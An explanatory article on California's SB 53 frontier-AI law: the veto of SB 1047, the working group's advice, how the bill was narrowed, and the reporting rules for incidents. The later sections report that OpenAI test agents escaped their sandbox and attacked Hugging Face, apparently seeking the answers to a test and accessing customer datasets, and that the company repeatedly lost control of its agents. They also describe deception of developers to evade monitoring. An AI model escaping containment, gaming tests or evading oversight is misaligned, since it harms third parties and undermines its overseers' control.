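Both ideas need the Legislature's approval, and CalCompute is not the administration's main concern. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists three recommendations: state safety standards with independent testing, emergency shutdown powers, and limits on AI that designs its own successors.

Romo supports GovOps's recommendations but considers safety testing "such a small aspect" of CalCompute's purpose. He wants universities, nonprofits and community organisations to have their own computing power and a say in how AI develops.

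## The veto, the working group and the transparency reports

Any AI bill by Wiener in 2025 would need the signature of the governor who had vetoed SB 1047. In their April analysis, Senate Judiciary Committee staff covered his reasons only by quoting two paragraphs of the veto message under "Prior Legislation".

Newsom wrote in his veto message that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He feared the bill would hold back useful innovation. He also objected that it set strict standards for even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

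The April version of SB 53 set almost the same threshold as SB 1047. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 1047 applied to developers of models trained with 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. SB 53 dropped the computing threshold but kept the cost threshold. Judiciary staff noted on page 7 that SB 53 defined "developer" narrowly, and on page 11 they quoted the governor, who had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only the most expensive models. They did not discuss whether his objection also applied to SB 53.

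Newsom's reasoning probably has less force against employee protections than against safety mandates, though this is an inference from the two bills, not an argument staff made. SB 1047 would have required safety protocols and outside audits, so the public might have assumed that any large model on the market had passed a test. A ban on retaliation doesn't suggest that a model is safe. It also leaves developers free to train and release what they like, so it does little to hinder innovation. The April version protected reports about extreme dangers, not about the basic functions that concerned Newsom.

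His point about small developers still holds. The April version would not have protected an engineer at a start-up who found that a cheap, specialised model could help someone make a biological weapon. Legislators often exempt small companies to spare them paperwork, but a ban on retaliation requires none. The bill could have banned retaliation by every developer and required only the largest to run an internal reporting channel.

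### The working group's advice

The April analysis never mentions Newsom's working group, even in the statement from Wiener and the letter from the sponsors that it reprints. The group published its draft report on 18 March 2025, and staff were still working on the analysis on 2 April, the date their only footnote gives for consulting the Washington Post article.

The working group published its final report on 17 June. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release Senator Scott Wiener's office issued after the bill passed, notes that the report endorses no specific legislation and promotes a policy of "trust, but verify". It also quotes the group's finding that, since the March draft, evidence had grown that models could help novices make weapons of mass destruction and that developers could lose control of their models.

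Like the bill's sponsors, the group concluded that whistleblower laws leave a gap when they protect only reports of lawbreaking. Its example was a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy. The group suggested that legislators consider protecting a broader range of reports, perhaps by borrowing the idea of "good faith" reporting from cybersecurity.

The rest of its advice went well beyond the April version. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes it at length:

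- **Transparency.** Developers should disclose the risks of their models, what they do about them and how the two relate. The group cited the tobacco industry as a warning about what happens when companies keep their own research on risks to themselves.
- **Incident reporting.** Developers should have to report incidents, and users should be able to. Governments already collect reports of medical complications, equipment failures and near misses in other fields.
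- **Third-party assessment.** Developers cannot fully understand the risks of their models alone. Outside evaluators are more numerous and more diverse, and they have no commercial ties to the developer.
- **Thresholds.** If a law uses computing power to decide which models it covers, the figure works best as a cheap first filter. Policymakers should be able to replace the measure as well as update the number.

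People who commented on the March draft had doubts about third-party assessment. They pointed out that the field was immature and lacked agreed standards, and that evaluators had trouble getting access to the models.

### A different passage from the same veto

Wiener amended SB 53 on 8 July, three weeks after the final report, and added the transparency duties. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard the new text on 16 July. Its staff analysis was 53 pages long, including the proposed amendments and long letters from both sides, compared with 12 pages for the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis.

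Assembly staff quoted on their first page a paragraph of the veto message that Judiciary staff had left out. Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols, but that any solution should rest on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. Judiciary staff had quoted the two paragraphs directly before this one, stopping just before Newsom accepted the need to act. Assembly staff also reprinted those two paragraphs, seventeen pages later.

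The extra paragraph in the July excerpt suggests that Newsom wanted a bill aimed at the largest models to have better evidence behind it. The April excerpt alone could give the impression that he would reject any such bill. Since the veto, he had commissioned a report to supply that evidence, so staff could present SB 53 as the next step in his own plan. They wrote that the bill "seeks to implement" the working group's recommendations.

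That was a fair description of the parts on transparency, incident reports and whistleblowers, but it was less accurate about third-party assessment, which the 8 July text did not require. Staff acknowledged the gap, and Wiener agreed to amendments that would make large developers hire independent auditors every year from 2030.

Another July amendment limited the bill to developers with annual revenue above $100 million. Staff described it as a response to the group's concerns about computing thresholds, but the group's final report cautions against thresholds based on company size, because small companies can build influential and risky models. It gives the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example.

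### The first opponents

The April analysis recorded no opposition. By July, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, the Insights Association and TechNet opposed it unless Wiener amended it.

The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued against SB 53 by quoting the same paragraph about "the most expensive and large-scale models" that Judiciary staff had included in their April analysis. They said a bill limited to large developers would miss dangerous models from small developers. The April analysis had not answered this objection, and it was stronger now that the bill required safety disclosures as well as employee protections.

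In the same letter, the groups asked Wiener to remove the new transparency reports and let developers rely on the model cards they already published, with only a high-level summary of their tests. So the groups wanted the bill to extend beyond large companies but require less of the companies it covered. Under those changes, the public would have learned little about the small, dangerous models the groups were warning about.

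In a letter, the Chamber of Progress worried that the safety protocols would burden start-ups. It also criticised the April version's threshold of $100 million in computing costs, which the July text had replaced with one of 10^26 operations. Its broader argument was that spending is a poor guide to danger. That objection applies to computing power too, and the working group partly agreed with it.

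### What the Act requires

As enacted, SB 53 places basic duties on every frontier developer and fuller duties on large ones. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to recognise dangerous capabilities, its precautions, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why. The Act does not set a minimum standard of safety, so a company can comply by following a weak framework.

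Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The basic report contains:

- the developer's website and a way for people to contact it
- the release date
- the languages the model supports and the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses, and any general restrictions on them

This is mostly product information. Large frontier developers must add the safety information, which consists of summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their framework. A developer can include all this in the model card or system card it already publishes. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why.

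Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. These reports are exempt from the public records law.

The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The penalty section covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that published no transparency report would break the law but face no fine under that section.

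### What legislators removed

The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists how legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Its staff still wrote that SB 53 sought to implement the working group's recommendations, but the body of the document refers only to "some" of them, where the July wording was "major provisions and recommendations".

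| | 8 July text | With the committee's July amendments | The Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold | None | $100 million | $500 million, for the fuller duties only |
| Independent audits | None | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Published | Summaries sent to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence |
| Loss of control counts as an incident if it causes | Death, injury or financial damage | Death, injury or damage to property | Death or injury |
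| Definition of a large developer | Attorney General can update it | Attorney General can update it | Department of Technology advises the Legislature |
| Maximum penalty | Left blank | $10 million | $1 million |

The Act lowered the maximum penalty, but some minor violations could now draw a larger one. Under the July amendments, a developer could have faced a $10 million penalty only for repeatedly and knowingly creating a serious danger. The limit for an innocent mistake that endangered nobody was $10,000, and a first offender could avoid paying by correcting the mistake within 30 days. The Act has neither the $10,000 limit nor the grace period. The business groups complained in September that a company could owe $1 million for a paperwork error, although the Act ties the amount to the severity of the violation.

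Removing the audits was the largest departure from the working group's advice. In July, Assembly staff had compared relying on developers' own assessments to letting students grade their own exams. They knew that few qualified auditors existed, but argued that a requirement with a distant start date would give the market time to grow. Without the audits, SB 53 no longer guaranteed auditors any clients. Critics had also raised the shortage of auditors with other bills, including AB 1405, which Judiciary staff listed as pending in April and which would set minimum standards of transparency, confidentiality and ethical conduct for AI auditors.

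Anthropic, by then a supporter, wrote that the bill put "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure, which is only partly true. A published framework lets outsiders compare a company's promises with what they can observe, and whistleblowers can report breaches that outsiders cannot see. But the Act does not require anyone independent to check whether the company follows its framework. A large developer only has to disclose how far it used outside evaluators, and it does not have to use any.

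### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to California's complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

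OpenAI probably did not have to report the intrusion under the Act. Wiener's office had described "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what companies must report, but the Act's definition is much narrower. Loss of control and unauthorised access to a model's weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also qualifies, but accounts of the intrusion describe nothing on that scale.

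The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit. OpenAI's agents got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. The state could argue that a hacking test is not designed to make models deceive their developer, so the exclusion does not apply. OpenAI could answer that exploiting a technical flaw is not deception.

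The wording that Wiener introduced on 8 July 2025 would have made it much easier to argue that an intrusion should be reported. It covered any loss of control that caused "damage to rights in money or property", and an intrusion that a company has to investigate and repair probably costs it money. Legislators removed that wording before the final vote.

Another weakness of the 15-day deadline is that it starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly gets more time to report. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, adds that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress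 that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems or on prompts to keep test models in check. The audits that legislators dropped might have exposed such weaknesses, but not in time for this attack, since they would have started in 2030.

### The Attorney General's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its precautions and obstructed the state's investigation. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's report on the complaint.

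The caption of the complaint cites two older laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute. SB 53 appears in neither the caption nor the opening allegations. The Act could still play a part in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices and a plaintiff can use a breach of another statute to show that a practice was unlawful. Bonta accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies, which would violate the Act if those policies were part of its published framework. He also accuses it of making misleading statements about safety, which the Act prohibits when they concern catastrophic risk.

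The older laws carry smaller penalties per violation than the Act but allow more control over what the company does next. Xinhua reports that Bonta is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law, compared with the Act's maximum of $1 million. He also wants court orders to stop OpenAI's alleged practices and the surrender of any profits from them, while the Act's penalty section provides only for fines.

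GovOps's November 2026 proposal for state safety standards with independent testing would bring back the outside checks that legislators removed in 2025. Two reviews under the Act are due sooner. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report annually on the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. By the same date, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department's review does not have to cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which matters most for cases like Hugging Face.
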